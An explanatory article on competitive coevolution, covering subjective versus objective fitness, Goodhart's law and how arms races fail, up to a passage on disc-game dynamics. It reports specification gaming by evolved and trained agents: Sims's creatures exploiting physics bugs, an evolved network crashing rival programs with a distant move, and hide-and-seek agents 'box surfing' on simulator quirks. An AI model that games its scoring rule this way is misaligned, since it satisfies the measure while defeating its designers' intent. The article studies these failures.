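# Competitive coevolution: how opposing populations fail, and whether an adversary makes specification gaming worse

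## What is competitive coevolution, and when does its failure count as gaming?

Competitive coevolution is a form of evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that borrow variation and selection from biology. Candidate solutions earn their scores in contests with opponents that are evolving at the same time. Researchers have used it to evolve backgammon and poker players, controllers for robots that chase or flee, and simulated attacks on computer networks together with the defences against them. Its main attraction is that the designer does not have to define good play, because candidates are scored by how they do against their opponents. The weakness of this scoring is that a candidate's score can rise because its opponents got worse, even if the candidate has not improved.

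### Search with a fixed yardstick

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates and scores each one using a rule called the fitness function. It then picks parents, favouring those with high scores, and mixes pairs of them to make offspring. It changes a few details of the offspring at random, replaces the parents with the offspring, and repeats the process from the scoring step.

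Cartlidge's doctoral thesis on coevolution, *Rules of Engagement* (2004), gives a toy example. The task is to find the 19-character phrase "Rules of Engagement" using an alphabet of 53 characters, including the space. The fitness function counts the characters that match. The best of the 100 random strings in the initial population had four characters right. By generation 11 the best had eleven, and generation 44 produced the whole phrase. By then the program had evaluated about 4,500 of some 6 × 10³² possible strings.

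The scoring rule in this example is fixed, so a string with 15 correct characters scores 15 in any generation, whatever other strings are in the population.

### When contests supply the score

Coevolution removes that yardstick. The usual set-up has two populations, which *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes as solutions and tests. A solution gains by passing a test, and a test gains by defeating a solution. Many authors call the solutions hosts and the tests parasites. A single population can also supply its own opponents. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds evolved control programs for simulated vehicles that played tag, and scored each program against several opponents drawn at random from its own population.

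Cartlidge uses the word coevolution only for systems in which the source of the score evolves in response to the candidates. A test set that somebody reshuffles every night would not qualify, because its changes don't depend on the candidates.

A payoff table records the result of such contests for each pairing of a candidate with an opponent. In the small invented table below, 1 means the candidate wins and 0 means it loses. There are only six possible opponents, and the current population contains opponents 4, 5 and 6.

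| Candidate | Opp. 1 | Opp. 2 | Opp. 3 | Opp. 4 | Opp. 5 | Opp. 6 | Score against current opponents | Score against all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Offspring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The offspring scores twice as high as its parent but beats half as many of the possible opponents. Selection acts only on the score against current opponents, called subjective fitness, so the offspring displaces the parent. Objective fitness is what the designer cares about, which here is the share of all possible opponents that a candidate beats. If opponents 1, 2 and 3 then replaced the current ones, the parent would beat all of them and the offspring would beat none, but the parent may already be gone.

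The score is often a rough measure of success even against current opponents. Pairing each of 100 candidates with one opponent takes 100 contests per generation, while pairing each with all 100 opponents takes 10,000. Contests can be simulations that need a lot of computation, so designers run fewer of them, and two candidates from the same population may then face different opponents. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore treat any ranking of candidates as a noisy estimate.

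It is usually impossible to tell how far the two kinds of fitness diverge in practice, because a designer who could easily compute objective fitness would have less need of coevolution. In *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, Yo and de Jong (2007) avoided this difficulty by choosing a problem small enough to test exhaustively. Their candidates were rules for updating a row of nine cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A good rule turns the whole row to whichever value was in the majority at the start. There are only 512 possible starting rows. They coevolved 100 rules against 64 starting rows, and in every generation they also computed how each rule would have done on all 512.

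They then calculated the correlation between subjective and objective fitness. In single runs it was negative in some generations, meaning that higher-scoring rules tended to be worse. Even so, for the same number of trials, coevolution found better rules than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that tested every candidate on all 512 rows, and the advantage was largest early in the search. This held for all four scoring methods the experimenters tried, over ten runs each. At least on a problem this small, selection that sometimes favors worse rules can still beat selection that is always right but requires eight times as much testing per generation.

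A flat score is no easier to interpret than a rising one, because two populations of programs can both improve a great deal while each still wins half of its contests. Biologists describe a similar pattern with the Red Queen hypothesis, which Van Valen proposed more than forty years before *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) reviewed it. The hypothesis holds that species must keep evolving to survive against enemies that are also evolving, while their average fitness stays the same.

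### Why designers accept a moving measure

For many tasks, a fitness function is hard to write. Cartlidge asks how one would write one for "tennis ability" or "amusement". With coevolution, the designer only has to be able to tell which of two players won. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* likewise presents the method as one for problems where no function for evaluating candidates is present or known, but notes that without an explicit measure it is hard to judge whether the algorithm is making progress.

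The other reason is that evolving opponents can keep the difficulty at a useful level. A random tennis player learns nothing from a champion, because it loses every point whatever it does, and a champion learns nothing from a beginner. Opponents that evolve alongside the candidates start out equally bad and, when things go well, improve at about the same rate. In Cartlidge's hypothetical example, a population of robot foxes chases a population of robot rabbits, and each forces the other to develop more sophisticated behaviour, with no fixed end point.

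Evolving opponents can also free a search that is stuck. Under a fixed fitness function, a population often settles on a decent solution that any small change would make worse. An opponent that exploits the solution's remaining flaw lowers its fitness, which gives the population a reason to move away from it. Hillis, whose 1990 work brought coevolution into computing, was trying to evolve sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. His ordinary evolutionary algorithm produced poor networks. He then evolved lists of numbers that the networks would fail to sort, and his best network used one more comparison than the best known at the time.

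### How arms races end

The hope behind all this is an arms race, a term that computer scientists took over from biology. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, describe how one starts: an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, the other lineage evolves a counter-adaptation, and if this goes on in both directions the result may be a runaway escalation. They also considered how such races end, and named four outcomes:

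- One lineage drives the other to extinction.
- One lineage reaches its optimum, and so keeps the other from reaching its own.
- Both lineages reach a mutual local optimum, as they think flowers and bees may have done.
- The race has no stable end and cycles continuously.

Most of these have a loose counterpart in software. Literal extinction is rare there because evolutionary algorithms normally keep population sizes fixed. Its counterpart is disengagement, in which one side wins so completely that every candidate on the losing side gets the same score and selection can't distinguish between them. A mutual local optimum corresponds to a mediocre stable state, in which both sides stop improving at a low level of skill. Endless cycling also occurs in programs, and one suspected cause is intransitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary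 Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, call this one of the central difficulties of coevolutionary methods.

A designer may be happy with the second outcome if the side at its optimum is the one she wanted to improve. The list also omits a common failure, overspecialisation, in which candidates exploit the weaknesses of their present opponents and neglect everything else. This can begin while the race is still running and both sides appear to be improving.

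### Gaming and Goodhart's law

Specification gaming means scoring well by the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes it as following the letter of the instructions but missing the intent, and points to a collection of cases by Lehman and colleagues. Suppose a designer wants simulated creatures that walk, and writes a fitness function that rewards them for how far the head travels in ten seconds. A tall creature may win by falling over, which satisfies the function as written but isn't walking.

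Goodhart's law is the broader idea. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone relies on them for control. People usually quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Its simplest model is *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the goal and *M* the measure. Picking the candidates with the highest *M* favours lucky noise as well as high *G*, so the *G* of those chosen tends to be lower than their *M*.

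Candidates that are worse than their scores suggest are not necessarily bad. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. The payoff table above is a small example of harm. *M* is the score against three current opponents, *G* is the score against all six, and selecting on *M* halves *G*. In coevolution, unlike in the simple model, *M* also changes from one generation to the next.

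Adversarial Goodhart is the variant in which an agent with its own goal causes the breakdown. Garrabrant proposed it in 2017 as one of four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant later modelled it. In their model, a regulator selects on *M* = *G* + *X*, where *X* is an error centred on zero. An agent with a different goal, *H*, knows this and selects beforehand for states in which *H* × *X* is large. Over all states, that product is uncorrelated with *H*. But the regulator favours high *M* and therefore tends to pick states where *X* is positive. Among those states, a large product goes with a large *H*, so the regulator's selection serves the agent's goal. Their other main case is the cobra effect, named after a story they call supposed history, in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

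Authors disagree about how broadly to apply the adversarial label. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves it for cases where the system under training actively manipulates the proxy. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the category is too broad to be very useful. Its author also worried, less confidently, that the category is defined in terms of agents while the neighbouring ones are defined in terms of statistics, but no longer presses this objection. The distinction between agents and statistics still matters for coevolution, because an evolved parasite has a score but need not have a plan.

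### What a contestant can exploit

The word "exploit" can mean several things in a contest. To illustrate with tag again, suppose a player's score is the share of time the other player spends chasing.

A player can exploit the simulator or the scoring rule. If the program checks for contact only at fixed intervals, a fast player may pass through its chaser between two checks. This trick works on every opponent, however good, but it isn't skill at tag.

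A player can exploit weaknesses particular to its opponents. If all the current chasers overshoot on left turns, a player that always turns left will escape them. But it has learned very little about tag in general, and a chaser that doesn't overshoot would quickly catch it.

Finally, two players can settle into an arrangement that suits both. They stay close together and tag each other back immediately, so they share the chasing equally and each gets half the points without running well. The arrangement lasts as long as no variant that tries to run away scores higher.

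Passing through the chaser is specification gaming on any definition. Whether the left-turner and the pair of mutual taggers also count is disputed, because the designer asked for players that beat their opponents, or at least do as well as they can against them. The left-turner is less clearly gaming than the mutual taggers. Reynolds reports that play in his experiments began very poor, and that slightly better strategies then began to exploit the weaknesses of others. A ban on exploiting opponents would have prevented the abuse, but it would also have stopped play from improving.

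On the other hand, hardly anyone runs a coevolutionary search to beat the opponents of one generation. The contest is a proxy for general skill, and a player that wins without that skill has followed the scoring rule but not the designer's intent. By this standard, the mutual taggers look more like a case of gaming, because the two sides were meant to put each other under pressure and no longer do. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the specification is the rule for scoring a single contest or the designer's purpose in setting two populations against each other.

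Whether we call a failure "gaming" matters somewhat in practice, because the word suggests a loophole that could be closed. More frequent contact checks would stop players from passing through each other, but they wouldn't affect the left-turner, which breaks no rule and will keep winning until it meets different chasers.

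## What did creatures competing for a cube exploit?

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and behaviour of simulated creatures that competed in pairs for control of a cube. That year he also used a version of the same system to evolve creatures without opponents, which he scored on fixed tasks such as swimming and jumping. Comparing the two projects gives some idea of which tricks come from competition and which come from any search for a high score. The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows both kinds of creature, along with outtakes of creatures that cheated in unexpected ways.

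### The creatures and the arena

Each creature is a set of rigid blocks connected by joints. Its genes form a graph in which each node describes a block and its joint, and each link describes where to attach the next block. A link can lead back to the same node, so one description can produce a chain of identical segments or several matching legs. The blocks also contain the creature's control system, made up of sensors, small processing units that add, compare or oscillate, and outputs that apply forces to the joints. Some sensors detect touch and joint angles. Others detect the direction of two lights, one in the cube and one at the centre of the opponent's body, so a creature can in principle react to its opponent.

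The two creatures start on opposite sides of the cube and have eight simulated seconds to gain control of it.

Sims had to decide which creatures would compete against each other. With a population of 300, pairing every creature with every other would take 44,850 contests per generation. Giving each creature one random opponent would take only 150, but the scores would be noisy. He settled on "all vs. best", in which every creature plays the highest scorer of the previous generation. That takes 299 contests, and the scores are comparable because everyone faces the same opponent. Most of his runs used two species, and in those each creature played the best member of the other species.

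The drawback is that a whole generation's selection depends on one opponent, whose strategy may be quite different from the previous champion's. Sims had no overall measure of success for comparing the schemes. He chose this one because its results looked the most interesting to him.

The top fifth of each generation survived, and those with higher scores had more offspring. Sims says a run with a population of 300 might take about four hours for 100 generations on a parallel computer with 32 processors. Some contests took longer to simulate than others, so to avoid leaving processors idle, the program cut off the slowest few in each generation and gave those creatures a score of zero. A creature could therefore die out because it was slow to simulate, even if it was competing well for the cube.

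### How the score worked

At the end of a contest, the program measured the distance from the centre of the cube to the nearest point on each creature. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two distances, the first creature's score is

*f*₁ = 1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

The second creature's score uses the same formula with the distances swapped. Scores lie between 0 and 2, and a tie gives each creature 1. The formula simplifies to 2*d*₂ / (*d*₁ + *d*₂), so only the ratio of the distances matters.

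Suppose both creatures end up at distance 1 from the cube. The first would have scored about 1.33 if it had either halved its own distance (1 + 0.5/1.5) or doubled its opponent's (1 + 1/3). A creature can therefore gain as much by keeping its opponent away from the cube as by getting closer itself.

A creature that has already reached the cube gains more by keeping its rival away than by moving closer, because distance is measured to the cube's centre and a creature touching the outside can't get much closer. If the faces are 0.5 from the centre and both creatures are touching a face, each scores 1. A creature that then shoves its opponent back to a distance of 1.5 raises its own score to 1.5, and if it shoves the opponent back to 4.5, it scores 1.8. Sims intended the scoring to reward winning by a large margin. He also gave extra credit for surrounding the cube, by reducing the measured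 distance of a creature that touched the side of the cube facing away from its body.

### Falling onto the cube

A tall creature can reach the cube by toppling onto it, which requires almost no control. Sims thought this strategy inelegant and made two changes to discourage it.

The first was a starting zone behind a sloping plane that leaned away from the cube. Every creature had to fit behind the plane, so taller creatures started further back. If the plane leaned at 45 degrees, a rigid column two metres tall would start two metres behind the foot of the plane. When it fell, its tip would only just reach the foot, no closer to the cube than a shorter column's would.

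The second change let each body settle under gravity into a stable position before the contest, so a creature could no longer start in a pose that would collapse by itself.

Even with these changes, some of the creatures Sims describes reached out while falling forward and landed on top of the cube. But because their bodies had already settled under gravity, they would have had to use their joints to start the fall.

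### What the creatures did to each other

Progress varied a lot between runs. Some species took many generations to reach the cube at all, while others had a fairly successful method within 10 or 20. They stretched out arms, crawled like inchworms, rolled, or walked on something like legs. The results became more interesting when both species could reach the cube, because each then evolved ways to hinder the other:

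- A two-armed creature covered the cube so that its opponent could not get at it.
- A large creature nudged the cube aside and then pinned its smaller opponent down.
- Several creatures batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other.
- Another large creature walked away with the cube.

Some of these counter-strategies exploited a specific weakness, and the other species could foil them with a small change over a few generations. Others defeated the original strategy permanently, so the losing species had to evolve something new to regain the lead. The lead changed many times in some runs, but in one of the four runs Sims plotted, one species succeeded early and the other never challenged it effectively in 100 generations. Such dominance can leave selection little basis for favoring one loser over another, although Sims's graded score did distinguish narrow losses from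 heavy ones.

Sims then matched the best creatures from many runs against each other. Batting the cube aside and catching it seemed to be the most successful strategy, and the overall winner did this very quickly. The creature that walked off with the cube beat some opponents by a large margin but tended to lose to faster ones because it took too long to reach it. A crab-like creature walked well but continued blindly past the cube and over its opponent.

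The crab was an extreme case, but Sims noted that most of the creatures behaved in much the same way whatever their opponent did. Only a few adapted, such as an arm-like creature that used its light sensors to follow the cube when it moved. He suggested that it may have been easier for a species to adapt over generations than to evolve adaptive individuals. A fixed routine is enough when a creature only has to beat one opponent. Sims thought that evolving many species together might favour adaptive individuals, because each would have to defeat a wider range of strategies.

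More recently, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) evolved soft robots that wrestle in two dimensions, in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*. Their method evolves one side at a time against a fixed set of opponents. It then groups the resulting robots by behaviour, and the best of each group become the opponents for the other side. Compared with evolving only one side, this produced better wrestlers but a narrower range of behaviour. Unlike in Sims's scheme, the opponents in a generation differ from one another, but the method searches for good candidates against each opponent separately, so a robot does not have to beat them all.

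*CompetEvo* (2024) compares creatures with fixed bodies to creatures whose bodies can evolve, using three designs called ant, bug and spider. The versions with evolving bodies won more often than the originals. The experimenters also matched both versions against the other two designs, because an evolved creature could beat its original design by exploiting a weakness that the others don't share.

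### Creatures without opponents

Sims's other creatures of 1994 had no opponents, but they still found plenty to exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases, and Sims was a contributor.

For walking, he scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. He fixed this by letting the body settle first, as in the cube contest.

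The swimmers exploited an error in the simulated physics. The simulator at first used a simple method to calculate movement from one small time step to the next. This was accurate enough at ordinary speeds, but errors built up when something moved very fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors added energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers triggered a bug in the collision code by knocking the corners of two body parts together, which threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these problems, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

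Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, describe similar trouble when they rebuilt the system on ordinary PCs and scored creatures for movement. Some swimmers gave one push and then drifted to a halt. This beat most of the random creatures in the early generations, and the population often got stuck on that strategy. Other creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey concluded that, whatever fitness function they used, there often seemed to be a way to score highly without doing what they had hoped for. They thought more careful scoring could presumably prevent this, but they had wanted a system that needed only a rough description of the task.

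### Which exploits needed an opponent?

One way to sort these cases is to suppose the contest had scored each creature only on its own distance to the cube. Falling onto the cube would still have helped, but pinning down the opponent, carrying the cube away or blocking access to it would not.

Sims invited the strategies that needed an opponent, such as pinning a rival, because his formula gave points for keeping the other creature away from the cube. It is hard to call these strategies specification gaming. He did try to stop creatures from using falling as a strategy, but falling had also appeared among his walkers, which had no opponents.

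Sims does not report any physics exploits in the cube contest, but this is weak evidence that competition prevents them. The simulator he describes for the contest calculated movement more accurately than the one the twitching swimmers exploited. He also warns, for both projects, that evolving creatures will inevitably find any bug that leaks energy.

### A move that crashed the other players

Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which the exploit depended entirely on the opponents. In 1997, a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row, a form of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs that searched possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding let it specify squares extremely far away.

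The network evolved to play a move on a distant square right away, and this won a lot of games. The other programs stored the board in memory and enlarged it to include that square, so they ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

The distant move would have wasted a turn against a program that stored only the occupied squares. It also had nothing to do with skill at five-in-a-row, so it is much closer to specification gaming than pinning a rival is. However, nothing in the account indicates that the other students' programs were evolving in response, so this contest was not coevolution in the strict sense.

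### Physics exploits in hide-and-seek

In a later contest, the opponents did adapt. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned through self-play, in which a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Baker pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* that this was not evolution, though he saw analogous patterns.

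The arena contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and agents could lock objects in place. At each step, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise. The seekers received the opposite score. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected progress to stop at that point, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the fort. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground,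 and a box moved with the agent holding it. The hiders responded, at 458 million games by Quanta Magazine's count, by locking every box before they built their fort.

Box surfing depended on a quirk in the simulator, like the jumpers' collision bug, but it was useful only because the hiders had built forts and taken away the ramps. Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth of six stages in the agents' growing skill, but they also list it among the unwanted behaviours that exploit small inaccuracies in the environment.

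By locking the boxes, the hiders partly prevented the seekers' exploit, much as Sims had prevented exploits by patching his simulator by hand. But the quirk was still there, and the hiders' rewards kept falling even after they had learned this defence. Baker and colleagues think teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

OpenAI notes in its post on the project that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics in unintended ways. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists more examples. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly unless the researchers penalised them for leaving the play area. In the main experiment, agents lost 10 points for going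 too far outside it. The designers apparently could not rely on the opposing team to stop hiders from running away, so they had to change the reward.

Baker and colleagues also tried a variant in which the seekers scored by collecting food and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation time, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes, much as Sims's large creature had pinned its smaller rival.

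This variant penalized hiders for going too close to the walls after the preparation time, to keep them near the food. When the researchers removed the penalty, the trapping strategy appeared after half as much training. When they applied it from the start of the game, the strategy took twice as long to appear, and the hiders learned to stay in the middle and push the seekers into the corner with a long box.

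## Why do pursuers and evaders return to abandoned strategies?

The hide-and-seek teams moved from one trick to the next over hundreds of millions of games. In other contests, a population replaces a strategy, then returns to it some generations later. This cycling can happen even when every change helps against the current opponents, because a strategy that beats them may lose to earlier ones.

### A game with no best move

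Rock-paper-scissors is a simple intransitive game. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so nobody can rank the three moves from worst to best.

Imagine a very large population in which each player always makes the same move and meets opponents at random. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the shares of rock, paper and scissors players. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rock players beat scissors and lose to paper, so on average they earn *s* − *p*. The replicator equation, the usual model of selection in evolutionary game theory, multiplies each share by the amount by which its players' payoff exceeds the population average, and the result is the share's rate of growth. The population average is zero here, because every win is someone else's loss. With a dot for the rate of change, this gives

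*ṙ* = *r*(*s* − *p*)

*ṗ* = *p*(*r* − *s*)

*ṡ* = *s*(*p* − *r*)

The three terms in brackets are the rates of change of the logarithms of the three shares, and they always add up to zero. The sum of the logarithms therefore never changes, and neither does the product *r* × *p* × *s*.

When each move has a one-third share, all three growth rates are zero and the shares don't change. Their product is then at its maximum of 1/27, or about 0.037. Because the product stays constant over time, a population that starts with unequal shares never reaches equal ones. None of the three moves can die out either, since that would take the product to zero. The shares circle the equilibrium in a closed loop.

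Suppose half the players choose rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, so the product of the three shares is 0.03. Paper does best and spreads until the shares are 20% rock, 50% paper and 30% scissors. Then scissors spread, and the shares reach 30% rock, 20% paper and 50% scissors. Then rock spreads, and the population returns to its original shares.

Evolutionary algorithms usually work in separate generations, which makes the loop widen. The table starts from the same mixture. In each generation, a strategy's share is multiplied by 1 plus the average payoff of its players.

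| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.390 | 0.160 | 0.0281 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.503 | 0.150 | 0.0262 |
| 3 | 0.224 | 0.602 | 0.174 | 0.0235 |

The product now falls because the three multipliers are positive and always average 1, so multiplying them together can't give more than 1. With each cycle, the most common move comes closer to taking over completely.

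### Chance and mutation

Real populations are finite, so chance also changes the shares. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) shows that in this version of the game, chance makes the population drift towards the edge, where moves die out. Once scissors are gone, paper beats rock and takes over, and without mutation the population stays that way. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) notes that a finite population can lose a move by chance even when payoffs pull it towards equal shares.

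Mutation brings lost moves back. In *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009), each move mutates into each of the others at a rate *μ*, which adds *μ*(1 − 3*r*) to the equation for rock's share, *r*, and similar terms to the other two equations. These terms raise any share below one third and lower any share above it. If a win and a loss have equal and opposite payoffs, as above, mutation at any constant rate makes a very large population spiral towards equal shares.

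The cycles can last if a win adds 1 to a player's payoff and a loss subtracts *ε*, where *ε* is greater than 1. Without mutation, the swings grow until the population is almost all rock, then almost all paper, then almost all scissors. With a mutation rate below (*ε* − 1)/18, the swings settle into a regular cycle that continues indefinitely. At higher rates, they die away. For *ε* = 1.9, the threshold is 0.05.

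Small populations, like those in most coevolution experiments, can easily lose a strategy altogether. The strategy can then return only by mutation, and it spreads only if the current opponents are vulnerable to it.

### A game of tag with a best strategy

Some contests of pursuit and evasion don't have this circular structure. In Reynolds's game of tag, the vehicles had no momentum and could turn by any amount at each step. The best strategy was therefore for the chaser to turn straight towards the other player, and for the other player to turn directly away.

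Reynolds carried out seven runs with populations of 1,000 to 5,000 control programs. The programs could read the opponent's relative position and who was "it", and returned a steering angle. Each program played four 25-step games against each of six opponents.

In the run with 5,000 programs, both players moved at the same speed. Programs that drove straight ahead spread early as evaders, since driving straight works well when the chaser is behind. The early chasers drove in loops or moved erratically, which was enough to catch aimless opponents. Later evaders drove straight if the chaser was behind them and otherwise turned at random until it was. Chasers kept getting better at catching poor evaders, but they couldn't catch an equally fast vehicle that kept moving away.

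In another run, with 1,000 programs, Reynolds made the chaser 25% faster, and both pursuit and evasion improved steadily. He compared the population with a player that used the best strategy. That player's score fell from 93% at the start to about 60% after 22,000 new programs, and later to between 55% and 60%. After about 215,000 programs, one of the top scorers in the population earned 49.3% against that player over 100 games.

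Reynolds reports no return to an abandoned strategy. He did not test new players against earlier ones, so he could have missed small cycles. Large cycles would be hard to reconcile with the steady fall in the best player's score.

### Predators and prey

In the mid-1990s, Cliff and Miller simulated pursuers and evaders whose eyes evolved along with their nervous systems. Pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, and evaders evolved eyes that pointed sideways or backwards. Cliff and Miller concluded that both became good at their tasks but were adapted specifically to their opponents' current counter-strategies. Nolfi and Floreano write in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution* that the published data do not settle whether the populations cycled.

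Nolfi and Floreano's own 1998 experiment produced much clearer cycles. They simulated two Kheperas, which are small wheeled laboratory robots, in a square arena 47 centimetres across. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view. The prey had no camera but could move twice as fast. Each robot had eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, that detected objects within 3 or 4 centimetres. A small neural network with a fixed layout controlled each robot, and only its connection strengths and thresholds evolved.

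A population of 100 predators and a population of 100 prey evolved for 100 generations in each of ten runs. Each robot faced the best opponents from the ten previous generations. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 control steps, and the prey scored 1 if it escaped. The best 20 robots in each population had five offspring each, and every bit of the genome had a 2% chance of mutating.

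In all ten runs, each side alternated between two broad strategies. Predators either chased the prey or stayed in roughly the same area and attacked when the prey came into a good position. Prey either waited near a wall until they sensed a predator or moved quickly around the arena.

| | Prey wait near a wall | Prey keep moving |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator chases** | Predator usually wins | Prey usually escape |
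| **Predator waits to ambush** | Prey escape | Predator usually wins |

If predators chase and prey wait, the prey gain by starting to move. Predators then gain by waiting, which makes keeping still safer for the prey, so predators gain by chasing again. If we treat each of these outcomes as certain, the replicator equation gives the same result as for rock-paper-scissors. The product of the four strategy shares, two for predators and two for prey, stays constant, and the populations cycle around an even split.

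The best run of the experiment followed the expected order only in part. Predators began to ambush at generation 10, switched to chasing after 28 generations, and returned to ambushing at generation 57. Prey began to move fast at generation 21, stopped after 15 generations, and started again at generations 58 and 98. The changes around generation 37 fit the expected order, since the prey stopped moving and the predators started to chase about two generations later. But the prey had first begun to move while the predators were ambushing, when moving should have been a poor choice. Nolfi and Floreano explain the mismatch by saying that each strategy was a class of similar ones, that wins were probabilistic, and that some strategies were easier to find than others.

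The prey also found a hybrid strategy of moving in circles while they waited, then fleeing at speed once they sensed a predator. In principle this could work against both chasing and ambushing, but it did not last. Suppose the hybrid escapes 70% of the time from either kind of predator, while waiting by a wall escapes 90% of the time from ambushers and 30% from chasers. The hybrid does better on average, but prey that wait by a wall will displace it for as long as the predators ambush. Nolfi and Floreano thought something like this happened, and that the prey also sometimes sensed the predator too late.

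### How populations forget

An old strategy can work again once opponents have lost the ability to counter it. They lose it partly because some skills conflict, since prey can't keep still and keep moving at the same time, and partly through mutation. While every predator waits in ambush, the ability to dodge a chaser is of no use to the prey, so selection doesn't remove mutations that damage it. After enough of these mutations, most of the prey can no longer dodge, and a predator that chases does well again.

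This can happen quickly at a mutation rate of 2% per bit. Suppose that dodging depends on ten particular bits of the genome. The chance that none of them changes in one generation is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Over 15 generations, which is how long the first fast-moving phase lasted in the best run, that chance falls to about 5%. A real skill would usually fade more gradually, because some bits make only a small difference to a connection's strength.

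Reynolds's players offer indirect evidence that selection maintains only the skills that contests test. Many evaders in the equal-speed run fled efficiently when a chaser was close but otherwise turned at random, which did not lower their scores. In the run with faster chasers, the top-scoring program that Reynolds analysed steered almost perfectly when its opponent was in the usual direction, and less well when the opponent was to the side. However, these programs may never have had the missing skills, so they are not clear cases of forgetting.

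Populations may also keep some trace of the strategies they abandon. Nolfi and Floreano argue that cycling favours genomes that need only a few changes to switch from one class of strategy to another. If so, a population could recover an old strategy much faster than it evolved that strategy the first time.

### What makes cycling weaker

Nolfi and Floreano suspected that the prey's poor senses were part of the problem. The prey couldn't detect a predator that approached from the rear left or rear right. They had little warning from other directions, since a predator at full speed covered 4 centimetres in half a second, leaving the prey about five control steps to react.

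They repeated the experiment with a 220-degree camera on the prey and changed nothing else. This time both populations became better, on average, at beating the best opponents from the whole run. In the best of the ten runs, the top robots up to generation 80 could beat most earlier opponents, though the predators got worse in the last 20 generations. Prey that could see a predator coming could improve how they fled, so they had less need to switch strategies.

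Nolfi and Floreano also suggest, without testing it, that a richer environment would help. A robot that has to avoid fixed obstacles needs that skill whatever its opponents do, so a sudden change of strategy that sacrifices the skill is less likely to benefit the robot. Competing against several populations at once should have a similar effect, because a change would have to work against all of them. Learning could also help if individuals could adjust to different opponents within their lifetimes.

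Changing how test opponents were chosen also weakened cycling. The original robots, without the extra camera, improved steadily when the experimenters drew the ten opponents from all previous generations instead of the last ten. Ten generations had apparently been too short a span, since some phases lasted longer.

### Selection with nothing to maximise

Recent theory suggests that selection normally produces circling in a large class of contests. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) study symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. They show that essentially all such games are combinations of a simple one called the disc game, exactly or to any required accuracy.

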